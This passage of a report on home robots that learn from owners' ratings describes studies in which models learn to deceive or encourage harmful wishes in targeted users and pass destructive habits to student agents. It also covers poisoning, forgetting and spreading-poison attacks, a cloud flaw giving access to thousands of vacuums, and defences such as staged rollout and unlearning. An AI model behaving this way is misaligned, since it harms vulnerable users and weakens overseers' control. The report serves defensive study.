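The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users while still giving everyone else sound advice. It could identify them from clues in their background even when nothing described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that forms without an attacker and has a type of person as its trigger.

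The remedies tested had limited success. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, made little difference in the therapy sessions. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking test the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

In that experiment, the model could see clues about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users don't reveal what they want. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on the reactions of simulated users, and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

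The original model told 34% of posters who were at fault that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users in training. It rose almost as much for posters who asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model mostly singled out the approval-seekers, as in the work of Williams and colleagues. It sided with almost all of them, right or wrong, and became stricter with the rest.

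A robot with long-term memory has plenty of clues about its owner. Suppose Margaret, from an earlier example, tells her robot she does not feel like going to her lunch club. The robot can encourage her to go or offer to keep her company at home. Lonely owners rate the offer 0.9 and the encouragement 0.5, while other owners rate the offer 0.4 and the encouragement 0.7. If the model cannot tell who is lonely, making the offer to everyone gets a higher average rating only when more than 43% of owners are lonely. If the model can tell from the robot's notes who is lonely, it can get a higher rating from those owners by making the offer, however few of them there are.

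### Evidence from real people

Both of those experiments used simulated users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or decisions, for example by confirming a delusion or dictating what to say to a partner. They also did so for conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, often because they already regretted it.

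Anthropic does not train directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in that study. Sharma and colleagues also used 360 invented prompts to test one of the reward models used to train Claude, and it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers. Raw ratings therefore look riskier than preferences a company has collected more carefully.

It is less clear that people want more flattery than they already get. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a clear preference for AI that validates people unconditionally. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 398 people to one of four versions of an assistant for discussions or writing tasks. Participants did not rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. But they rated a version that put accuracy first as less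 respectful and less satisfying, even though it had been instructed to be respectful. In a separate test, this version was right 82% of the time under pressure from a simulated user, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from frankness even if nobody wanted more flattery.

### Lonely and young owners

No published study appears to have trained a companion robot on its owner's ratings, so the evidence about lonely owners is indirect. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites a study in which robot pets reduced loneliness and depression among people with dementia in residential care. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that AI companions can ease loneliness in the moment, but that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, especially for people with little other support.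 An owner's thumbs-up after a pleasant evening records the short-term relief but not any loss of human contact.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) makes a similar point about AI models in general, which learn from approval in brief conversations even though people use them for long periods. According to Sharma and colleagues, randomised trials in that paper and another found no clear long-term benefits to wellbeing.

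Lonely owners may also supply more than their share of the ratings. If 10% of owners are lonely and each rates five times as many replies as other owners do, they provide 36% of all ratings. Limiting the number of ratings per account, a defence against attackers, would also reduce this imbalance.

Children often rate a robot's answers on matters their parents should decide. A child may well reward a robot for agreeing that bedtime can wait, in a conversation the parents never hear. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) cites research linking teenagers' use of AI companions to dependence, reassurance seeking and social withdrawal. A maker could use children's ratings to choose stories and games, but exclude those ratings when training the robot to give advice.

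### Forgetting older skills

A robot can also get worse when all its feedback is sound. Training on a new task changes weights that an older task relied on, so the model may lose the older skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One protection is to penalise changes to important weights:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \gamma \sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ measures errors on the new task, $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the earlier tasks, and $I_i$ is how much those tasks depend on it. A higher $\gamma$ preserves more of the old skills but limits how much the model can learn. Replay, another protection, mixes examples of the old tasks, or generated imitations of them, into the new training.

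An attacker can cause forgetting on purpose. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) trained small image classifiers on five tasks in a row and poisoned the data for the last two. In a test on handwritten digits with replay, accuracy on the first task was 93% without an attack. It fell to 50% when 1% of the later data consisted of first-task images with wrong labels, and to 17% when 5% did. Accuracy on the newest task hardly changed.

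The researchers' own method, PACOL, keeps the labels correct and slightly alters images from the new tasks. It did much less damage, leaving first-task accuracy at 83% or above, but was harder to detect. On a subset of the digits, the filters they tried caught at most 18% of the altered images, compared with up to 98% of the mislabelled ones. The attack had little effect on a dataset of small photographs.

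These classifiers are tiny compared with a robot's model, so the figures are a poor guide to how quickly a robot would forget. But they show why a maker should retest old skills after every update. A robot that has just learned to fold towels may have become clumsier at handing over a glass, even if its average success rate has gone up.

### Notes that lose the reason

Long-term memory can go wrong without any change to the weights. *Always-On Agents* warns that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired. Deleting old memories may prevent this, but it can also remove knowledge that will be useful again.

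Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested this in simulated homes in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* On day 14, one resident falls ill and stays at home for ten days, so a glass usually found in the kitchen is by the bed instead. The resident recovers and, in the longer runs, falls ill again on day 32. Nobody tells the robot about the illness, and it can check up to three rooms when looking for an object.

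Some versions of the robot kept every sighting, or at least every room where they had seen an object. Others kept only written notes, which a language model revised each night. The first column of figures comes from ten homes over 31 days. The other two columns come from three homes over 50 days. They show how far accuracy for objects that had moved to another room fell on the first day of each illness.

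| What the robot keeps | First room right | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| A list of rooms, latest first, with no language model | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Notes, each with a condition | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes that the model reviews and merges | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |

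The robots that kept records of sightings or rooms coped much better with the second illness, while those with only notes barely improved. When the researchers deleted everything seen during the first illness, the simple room list lost all of its advantage and the other two lost part of theirs.

The notes recorded where objects had moved but not the reason. A week after the resident recovered, 426 notes across the ten homes still placed objects where they had been during the illness, and none mentioned illness. In a separate test, the researchers told the model that the resident was ill. It predicted the new locations well, but in seven of eight runs it dropped the reason in a later revision. In one of those runs, it did so after seeing the resident in the office just once.

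Three simulated homes are a small sample, and these robots recognised every object perfectly. Still, the results show a drawback of using expiry dates to limit the harm from planted notes, since an illness may return long after the robot has discarded what it learned. Storing the sightings took less than 75 KB a day, but they also record who was in which room, including when someone was ill, which raises a privacy concern.

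### Learning from its own choices

A robot's behaviour affects the data it learns from. In Wang and Srivastava's study, the robot saw only the rooms it chose to check. Soon after the first illness began, the version with sightings and notes had already seen the object in its new place for 95% of the questions about moved objects. The version with the simple room list had done so for only 59%, because it had looked in fewer of the right rooms.

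Praise can also reinforce whatever a robot already does most. Suppose a robot plays jazz on 27 evenings and folk on three, and its owner praises two-thirds of each. The log then contains 18 favourable reactions to jazz and two to folk. A robot trained only to imitate praised choices will keep playing mostly jazz, although the owner likes both equally. Dividing the praise by the number of times the robot played each kind of music corrects this, as long as the robot also logged the evenings without praise. Three evenings are still very little evidence, so the robot should sometimes try the less usual choice.

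When a fleet shares one model, each round of training changes how every robot behaves, which in turn changes the conversations used in the next round. Meta's most heavily tuned version said goodbye more often, so its logs would contain more goodbyes for the next round of training to reward. Owners who disliked the change might stop using their robots, leaving the maker with ratings from those who liked it. One safeguard is to take part of each round's training data from a fixed collection recorded before the robots began learning from their owners.

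### Measuring drift

Live ratings and conversations are a poor measure of drift because the users may have changed as well as the model. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common among rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the cause was new models, a different mix of users or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot.

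Running the same probe questions and tasks on every version removes that uncertainty. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of Meta's model on the same 10,000 prompts, and the predicted hearts closely matched the hearts that users later gave (correlation 0.95). But this kind of test measures how much users like the responses, so the versions that kept saying goodbye would have passed. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

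Off-the-shelf flattery tests may not be enough either. They largely missed the changes that both Williams and Zhang found. Zhang and colleagues detected the change by including posters who were at fault as well as posters who were not. If $H$ is the share of blameless posters whom the model supports and $F$ is the share of posters at fault whom it supports, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

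where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The value $d'$ shows how well the model tells the two groups apart, and a lower $c$ means that it supports people more readily. The original model supported 61% and 34%, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.7 and a $c$ of about 0.07. If the shares rose to 75% and 50%, $d'$ would stay at about 0.7 but $c$ would fall to −0.34. The model would be as good a judge as before but would approve of more people in both groups, which is the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. A robot maker could write similar probes about medicines, with an owner who has a good reason to skip a tablet in half of them and a bad one in the rest.

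The question set has to be fairly large. Reliably detecting a rise from 34% to 37% takes about 4,000 questions per version, or fewer if the maker compares the answers question by question. Running the same version twice also helps. When Wang and Srivastava repeated a test with identical prompts, the results for each home differed by 1.9 points on average.

Each new version needs to be compared with a fixed reference model as well as the previous release. Otherwise, ten updates that each add one point of flattery could all pass a two-point limit. Distance from the reference model is a more general measure. It is the average of $r_\theta$, as defined for preference tuning, over the new model's own answers. It can reveal changes that no probe covers, but it can't show whether they are bad. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models trained without approval-seeking users could move away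 from the original without becoming more likely to endorse people who were at fault.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In the invented fleet of 20,000 robots, if owners in 400 homes (2%) began to receive harmful advice half the time, the rate for the whole fleet would be only 1%. The maker should therefore run each probe several times, with a different invented owner in the model's memory each time, such as a widower who rarely goes out, a ten-year-old or a busy couple. If the advice changes, someone should check whether the difference is justified. By using invented owners, the maker also avoids labelling real customers as lonely or gullible.

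### Personalisation or drift

The same change can be welcome in one home and harmful in another. If Margaret has fallen out with the lunch club's organiser and asks her robot to stop mentioning the club, she gets what she wanted. But the robot might also stop because she sounded pleased whenever it dropped the subject, even though she never decided that it should.

Whether the owner asked for a change is a useful test, but it does not settle every case. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model gave approval to users who said they wanted it, whether they were right or wrong. For example, an owner who asks a robot to be encouraging has not asked it to agree that she can skip her heart tablets.

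Separating manner from content may be more practical. Owners could choose how chatty, funny or gentle the robot is, while facts, safety advice and agreed medicine reminders stay the same at every setting. The maker can check that they do by asking the same questions at each setting. Automatic judges seem able to tell warmth from agreement. In a sample that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand, the judges wrongly counted only 7 of 52 warm but critical replies as endorsements. The maker would have to accept that some owners will still give frank answers lower ratings, as Naveed and Fain's participants did.

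Researchers disagree about whether more personalisation would help. Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a user's values could be less likely to lead that person astray. The effect of personalisation may depend heavily on how the robot learns. Margaret can read and delete a note saying she asked not to hear about the lunch club, but if the robot builds up a habit from her ratings, she has no such entry to read or delete. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends giving users control over what their AI companions remember.

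For habits that come from ratings, the maker could occasionally ask the owner about a specific change in the robot's behaviour. If the robot asked Margaret during a pleasant evening, it would probably collect another favourable rating. A message in the app the next morning would give her a better chance to think: "Your robot used to suggest going to the lunch club and has stopped. Would you like it to start again?"

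## How a bad update spreads through a fleet, and how it is caught and reversed

Suppose 20,000 robots each run their own software, and each day every robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reminding its owner to take tablets at the wrong time. About 20 owners a day get a wrong reminder, and hardly ever more than 35. If all the robots instead run one model, and the mistake comes from something they all meet, such as the clocks going back, the long-run average can be the same, but with no wrong reminders for 999 days and then 20,000 on the next. That is too many for relatives and pharmacists to sort out in one morning, although they can manage 20.

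Real fleets fall in between, because homes differ. A model that mistakes dark rugs for holes will fail only in homes with dark rugs, but it will fail in all of them, starting on the same day.

A shared model also prevents the maker from finding a bad update by looking for the machine that behaves differently from the others, which is a common way to find faults. The update changes every robot that receives it in the same way, so the maker has to compare the fleet's behaviour with how it behaved before, or with robots still running the old version. But the maker can also send a correction to every robot that received the bad update. Once the maker has fixed the rug problem, no home has to wait for its own robot to learn.

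### When updated robots supply the next training data

A bad update can also affect the fleet after it has been replaced, because the maker may train the next version on recordings of conversations and chores from robots that were running it. The 96 robots described earlier worked in such a loop, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* cites two other systems, SOP and LWD, that use robots' experience at work to improve the model they share.

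Whether poison survives this loop depends partly on how often requests touch on the poisoned subject. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of the training data of a language model with 8 billion weights. They then had the model answer ordinary requests, as a developer would to produce training data for a new model. With standard attacks, at most 1.1% of the answers contained the poison, and usually less than 0.5%. The researchers say this is because fewer than 0.25% of the requests in the public datasets they examined were related to the poisoned subjects.

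Poison designed to spread did much better, appearing in more than half of the answers in most tests and in up to 88%. Models trained on those answers were roughly as corrupted as the first model. A filter that looked for sudden jumps in how predictable the text was caught 87% of the crudest poison but only 29% of a disguised version. It also flagged 14% of clean examples.

The result for standard attacks is less reassuring for a large fleet, where a small share of replies can still be a large number. If 20,000 robots each give 50 replies a day, they produce 30 million a month, of which 0.1% is 30,000. A maker that trained on a random sample of 100,000 replies would pick up about 100 of those. As earlier sections described, the number of bad examples seems to matter more than their share, and in one experiment 100 false ratings were enough to shift a model's choices. Whether the poison dies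 out may therefore depend on how many replies the maker samples.

Removing every recording that shows the bad behaviour may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a software agent on 150 tasks that called for deleting a file or closing an account, until it did so by habit. The agent then planned 400 harmless jobs, such as writing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or mentioned deletion in any of 25 forms, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

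They gave this "student" ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of 1,500 trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of the difference came from the teacher's terse style, which taught students to act at once instead of looking first. To separate the effect of the teacher's style from that of its preferences, the researchers trained another student in the same way from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. In a test where agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect, the first student began with a destructive action 24.9% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the second. The first student permanently destroyed something in a third of its attempts.

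Results varied widely between training runs, with three runs of the main experiment giving rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A second model checked the filtered plans for any hint of deletion and found only one more to remove, but students still picked up the habit. They nearly always obeyed instructions that explicitly forbade destruction, however, which supports using fixed rules like those described for motors and door locks. A teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass on the behaviour. This suggests that backdoors may pass from teacher to student less easily than plain bad habits, although that teacher's training had also been weaker.

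*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports similar transfer in ordinary text. A model that had been told to love a certain animal paraphrased unrelated sentences. Training a second model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the sentences expressed dislike of it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that such transfer is fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time when given the same standing instruction as in training, and 12.9% of the time with no instruction. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.

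Dang and colleagues also trained add-ons, so full training might have weakened the effect they found too. But a robot maker could easily meet both of Nief's conditions, because add-ons take little computing power to train and a maker has good reason to give its robots the same standing instruction in training and in use. None of these experiments involved a robot that moves. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) found that image generators can reproduce a backdoor's trigger in the pictures they make, and that vision models trained on those pictures inherit the backdoor.

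A maker can weaken the loop by recording which version of the model produced each reply or movement, and by not training on a new version's output until that version has proved reliable. Dang and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspecting the data. A tester might, for example, ask a robot to tidy a table with a half-finished jigsaw on it.

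### The cloud as a way in

So far the bad data has come from robots that owners or attackers controlled one at a time. A flaw in the maker's cloud can give an attacker access to thousands of robots at once.

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the digital token that identified him as its owner. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the same token gave him access to nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including live camera pictures, sound and maps. A stronger password would not have prevented this, because the server recognised him as a real customer but did not restrict him to his own device, as Engadget's *Robot vacuums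 have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* explains.

According to DroneXL (2026), the weak point was the message broker, the server that relays messages between the robots and DJI's cloud. The broker sorts messages into topics, and anyone who had logged in could subscribe to all of them at once. Some of DJI's home batteries used the same server and were also visible to subscribers.

Azdoufal told The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own review had already found the problem in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it, and that the company found no evidence of misuse. It sent automatic fixes on 8 and 10 February. DJI calls the issue fully resolved, but DroneXL reported on 17 February that at least one vulnerability was still open.

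Hookii's mower had even weaker protection. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, supervised by people, to test three consumer robots. The agent got into one mower over the local network without a password and found the mower's login for Hookii's message server. Every mower in the fleet used the same login. The server's administrator account still had its factory password, which let the researchers list 267 connected mowers and confirm that they could send commands to any of them. The agent found 38 vulnerabilities across the three products in about seven hours.

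An attacker with stolen credentials, such as tokens and keys, may not need a flaw in the product. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the security company Thales in which 67% of organisations that had suffered cloud attacks pointed to credential theft.

Both cases were failures of access control, and neither involved poisoning. Nobody reported false training data. Azdoufal found the DJI flaw by accident, and the team that tested the mower was looking for weaknesses to report. Poisoning would be harder to notice than a stranger watching through the camera, because the robots would keep working and behave only slightly differently.

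But similar access to a fleet that learns could be very useful to a poisoner. Someone who can only read messages learns what the robots record, which helps them design false examples that look ordinary. Someone who can send commands can make thousands of robots act out a scene, such as driving past a spill without cleaning it, and the robots will upload genuine recordings of it. If the server also accepts messages in a robot's name, the intruder can report the run as a success or submit a rating that no owner gave.

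This would undo several of the defences described earlier. In the invented fleet, an intruder with 7,000 robots could supply 35% of the month's ratings without exceeding the limit of five ratings per account. A secret key inside each robot would not stop the intruder from commanding real robots, which would sign their recordings as usual. The maker would have to log the commands too, so it could leave out any run that neither the owner nor the robot's own schedule had started.

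### What a trial release can catch

Releasing updates in stages limits how many homes a bad update reaches, whatever its source. Exposure can be measured in robot-days, where one robot-day is one robot running for one day. If the maker of the invented fleet sends an update to all 20,000 robots and discovers a fault after three days, the exposure is 60,000 robot-days. If it first tries the update on 1% of the fleet, or 200 robots, the exposure over the same three days is 600 robot-days.

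A small trial also has fewer chances to reveal the fault. If the fault appears with probability $p$ on each robot-day, independently of the others, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ robot-days is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If a fault appears on average once per 1,000 robot-days, a trial of 200 robots for three days (600 robot-days) has about a 55% chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the maker needs about 3,000 robot-days, either by running the same 200 robots for 15 days or by running 1,000 robots for three.

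Adding a middle stage helps a great deal. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each stage lasts three days and that the maker recognises the fault the first time it appears and stops the rollout at the end of that stage.

| Release plan | Average number of times the fault occurs before the maker stops |
|---|---|
| All robots at once | 60 |
| 1%, then all | 34 |
| 1%, then 10%, then all | 4 |

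The second stage adds 6,000 robot-days, during which a fault this common almost always appears. It also delays a good update by three days.

It is optimistic to assume that the maker recognises the fault. If owners report only one fault in five, the maker has an 89% chance of missing it in the 600 robot-day trial. The fault is even harder to detect if the old version also had it, but less often. Suppose the old version knocked over a glass once per 1,000 robot-days and the new version does so twice as often. In the small trial, the maker should expect 0.6 knocked-over glasses with the old version and 1.2 with the new one, which is too small a difference to detect. In the 10% stage, the expected numbers are 6 and 12, a large enough difference to raise suspicion.

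A fault that affects a small group can also go undetected. If 2% of owners are especially lonely, a random trial of 200 robots includes about four of them, which gives only 12 robot-days over three days. The trial would miss a fault that appears in those homes once per 100 robot-days 89% of the time. Many makers would also be tempted to start with employees and enthusiasts, who may be younger and more forgiving of faults. A better trial would include more homes from the groups the maker worries about, with their consent.

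The length of the trial may hardly matter for a backdoor. The formula depends on the fault having some chance of appearing each day, and $p$ is zero if nobody in the trial says the trigger phrase. The attacker can wait for the full release before using it. A short trial can also miss drift, because a robot that slowly makes its owner more dependent may seem delightful for three days.

To catch faults that emerge slowly, the maker can keep a small, randomly chosen group of robots on the old version for several months. Comparing them with the updated robots over the same period separates the effect of the update from that of events such as Christmas or a heatwave. The group also supplies recordings that the new model has not influenced. Its owners have to wait for improvements, so the maker should rotate the group and never hold back a safety fix.

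A slow rollout adds risk when the update is a security fix. If DJI had sent its February fix to 1% of its robots for three days, the other 99% would have stayed accessible to strangers during that time. A server fix like that needs to go out quickly, while new behaviour can usually wait.

### Installing an update and taking it back

A robot must verify that an update comes from its maker. Updates for the two other products that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined, an exoskeleton for walkers and a window-cleaning robot, had no cryptographic signature. The exoskeleton relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from the file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new one. A signature requires a secret key that only the maker holds, and the robot can check the signature with a matching public key. The researchers also wrote test data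 to the window cleaner's update service without any such check.

A signature proves where a model came from, but not that the model is any good. If the maker has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, it will sign the result like any other release.

Robots should refuse software with an older version number, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a genuine, signed version with a known security hole. But the same rule would stop a maker from rolling back to last month's model. The maker can avoid this by releasing the old weights under a new version number and keeping them separate from the security software, so that restoring the model's earlier behaviour does not also restore an old security hole.

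Where the model runs on a server, the maker can switch versions centrally. OpenAI took about a day to do this in the flattery episode of 2025. If the invented fleet returned to its old model evenly over one day, it would add 10,000 robot-days of exposure. Where the model runs on the robot, a download could take much longer, since 14 billion weights at two bytes each come to 28 GB. The robot can avoid the wait by keeping the previous version in storage. Robots that are switched off keep the bad version until they next connect, so they should check for a withdrawal notice before doing anything else.

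Restoring the old weights does not remove what the bad version wrote to memory. If for three days it output the claim that a cleaning fluid is safe on a hot stove, that claim may now be in the shared store and in hundreds of private memories. The maker could restore the store from a copy made before the release, but every household would lose three days of good entries. If each entry records which version wrote it, the maker can hide only the entries from the bad version and review them later. Private memories need the same treatment, but the owner may have to help review them, because a note such as "prefers the blue cup" could be correct even if the bad version wrote it.

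The maker can also release new entries in a shared store in stages. It could make them available to 1% of the robots first, or hold back any entry about medicines, heat or locks until a person has read it.

### Finding the bad data

To train again after a rollback, the maker has to know which data to leave out. Suppose version 11 is sound, and the maker trains version 12 on a batch that includes poisoned ratings from May. During June, the whole fleet runs version 12 and records its conversations, and the maker trains version 13 on those. In July, the maker discovers the problem and goes back to version 11. If it then trains version 14 on everything except the May ratings, the June conversations with version 12 may bring the fault back.

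To prevent this, the maker needs a record of lineage. It has to store the robot, date and model version for every recording, and the starting version and list of recordings used for every new version. It can then trace the poison from the May ratings to versions 12 and 13, and on to everything those versions said in June. The owners' questions from those June conversations are still usable, but the robots' replies are not.

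Dang and colleagues make a related recommendation for software agents. A model can inherit a habit from data that looks harmless, so they argue that its safety record should name the model that generated its training data.

Retraining a model to remove the effect of bad data can fail if some of that data is missed. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of the training images for several image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers without the manipulated images that a developer was assumed to have found. Even removing 80% of the manipulated images did not get rid of the harmful effect, because the classifiers still learned it from the remaining 20%. The pattern was similar when only 0.2% of the images were poisoned.

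If an attacker supplied 1,000 false ratings to the invented fleet and the maker found 800, the remaining 200 would still be twice the number that shifted a language model's choices in the experiment above. A cautious maker would therefore remove everything from any robot that had supplied false data, and perhaps everything on the affected subject from that month. A large fleet would lose little data this way, since dropping 200 robots removes 1% of the ratings.

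Retraining may be expensive. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts a single training run of a very large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. But a robot maker that starts from someone else's finished model only has to repeat its own, much smaller, stage of training, provided it kept a copy of the starting weights and those weights were not already poisoned.

The maker can also prepare by splitting the training data into parts called shards. In a method called SISA, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) includes in its history of the field, developers remove an example by retraining only on the shard that contained it. With 20 shards of 1,000 robots each, removing one bad robot's data would take a twentieth of the work of full retraining. If 200 hostile robots were scattered at random, however, each shard would contain about ten of them, and the maker would have to retrain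 everything. Sorting robots into shards by date and place of sale would help if the attacker had bought the hostile ones together. As *Unlearning in LLMs* points out, a developer cannot introduce such a scheme after training the model.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is meant to repair a model with less computation than retraining it without the bad examples. The developer gives an algorithm the trained model and the examples to remove, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on them.

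In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, although a real robot maker would be unlikely to find them all. No method removed the effects of all the attacks, even with a fairly large amount of computing. They concluded that the methods offered little advantage over retraining.

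*Position* (2026) suggests why removing the effects of poisoned examples is difficult. The examples are meant to change the model's behaviour on other inputs, such as causing a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, so a method that only stops the model from reproducing them leaves that behaviour in place. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* adds that existing tests often can't show whether a language model has forgotten something or only suppresses it under the conditions of the test.

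Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive check. Before training, they add a little random noise $\xi_z$ to some of the examples and keep a record of it. After unlearning, they calculate for each marked example $z$

$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\epsilon\,\lVert g_z \rVert}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise and $g_z$ describes how the model's error on the original example would change if each number in the input changed slightly. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 marked examples, chance alone would rarely move their average further than 0.1 from zero, so an average of 0.3 would mean that something remained. A robot maker could mark some of its own recordings in this way and practise removing them before it had to deal with a real attack.

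Some methods can work when the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Goel and colleagues tested, weakens the weights that matter most to the examples found. It removed a simple backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images, but reduced the classifiers' overall accuracy. It failed completely when the manipulation swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs.

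The maker also has to decide what it wants the model to forget. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole kind of behaviour. If 100 false ratings made robots recommend a useless supplement, the maker could remove the influence of those ratings or try to stop robots from recommending any useless supplement. An owner who asks the maker to delete a recording needs only the recording's influence removed. After poisoning, the maker mostly cares about stopping the behaviour, and might do so by training the model on correct answers about supplements, although similar training did not remove the robot-arm backdoor described earlier.

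Until the methods improve, unlearning looks more like a stopgap than a repair. A maker could use it on a robot that has to keep working while the maker retrains the model from clean data.

### Robots that keep their data at home

An owner can also stay out of the fleet's learning, if the robot allows it. DJI has added a Local Data Mode to the Romo 2, the successor to the vacuum that Azdoufal drove. According to techAU, the robot needs the internet once, when it first maps the home. After the owner turns the mode on, the robot stores and processes maps and images itself, and can still navigate, avoid obstacles, run customised cleaning cycles and return to its dock.

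techAU expects owners to lose anything that depends on the cloud, such as starting the robot from the office, though DJI has not published a full list. DJI has promised the mode for future models, but its announcement did not mention the first Romo. The rival maker Matic processes data on the robot and sends maps to the owner's phone over the home wifi. Engadget notes exceptions in Matic's privacy policy, such as remote use of the app, which can send encrypted data through the cloud if the owner agrees.

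A vacuum cleaner would lose little by working offline. A talking robot would lose more, because many rely on a large language model that runs on a server, and a smaller model on the robot would probably hold a poorer conversation. It would also miss what the fleet had learned from other households, including the correction for dark rugs.

Staying local keeps a home's recordings out of shared training and protects the robot from false entries in a shared store, but not from a bad model that is already installed. A robot that never connects will keep running a version the maker has withdrawn, so the maker needs another way to reach the owner, such as a letter or recall notice, and a way to install the replacement from a phone or memory stick.

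## What law and standards require of products that keep learning

Suppose Margaret buys a robot with an arm in February 2027, and it passes every safety test on the day it arrives. The maker trains the fleet's shared model on owners' praise. Owners like getting their tea quickly, so over the summer the robots learn to let go of the mug a little sooner. In October, Margaret's robot lets go before she has a firm grip, and the tea burns her hand. Nobody attacked the fleet, and when the robot was new it would have waited. The legal questions are who should have noticed the change, who has to fix it, and who may owe Margaret money.

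The European Union has several laws that mention learning or software updates, but most of them are only now starting to apply. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The main law on moving machines, the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

| EU law | What it requires | Applies from |
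|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Makers consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety | 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report exploited security flaws and provide security updates | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
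| Machinery Regulation | Makers limit what a self-evolving machine can do | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk AI deal with feedback loops and data poisoning | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

### Which robots count as high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to describing Margaret's accident. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, its maker must reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The maker must also take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. A robot is in a feedback loop if users praise its quick handovers and that praise trains it to make quicker ones, though a lawyer could dispute whether letting go of a mug early is a "biased" output.

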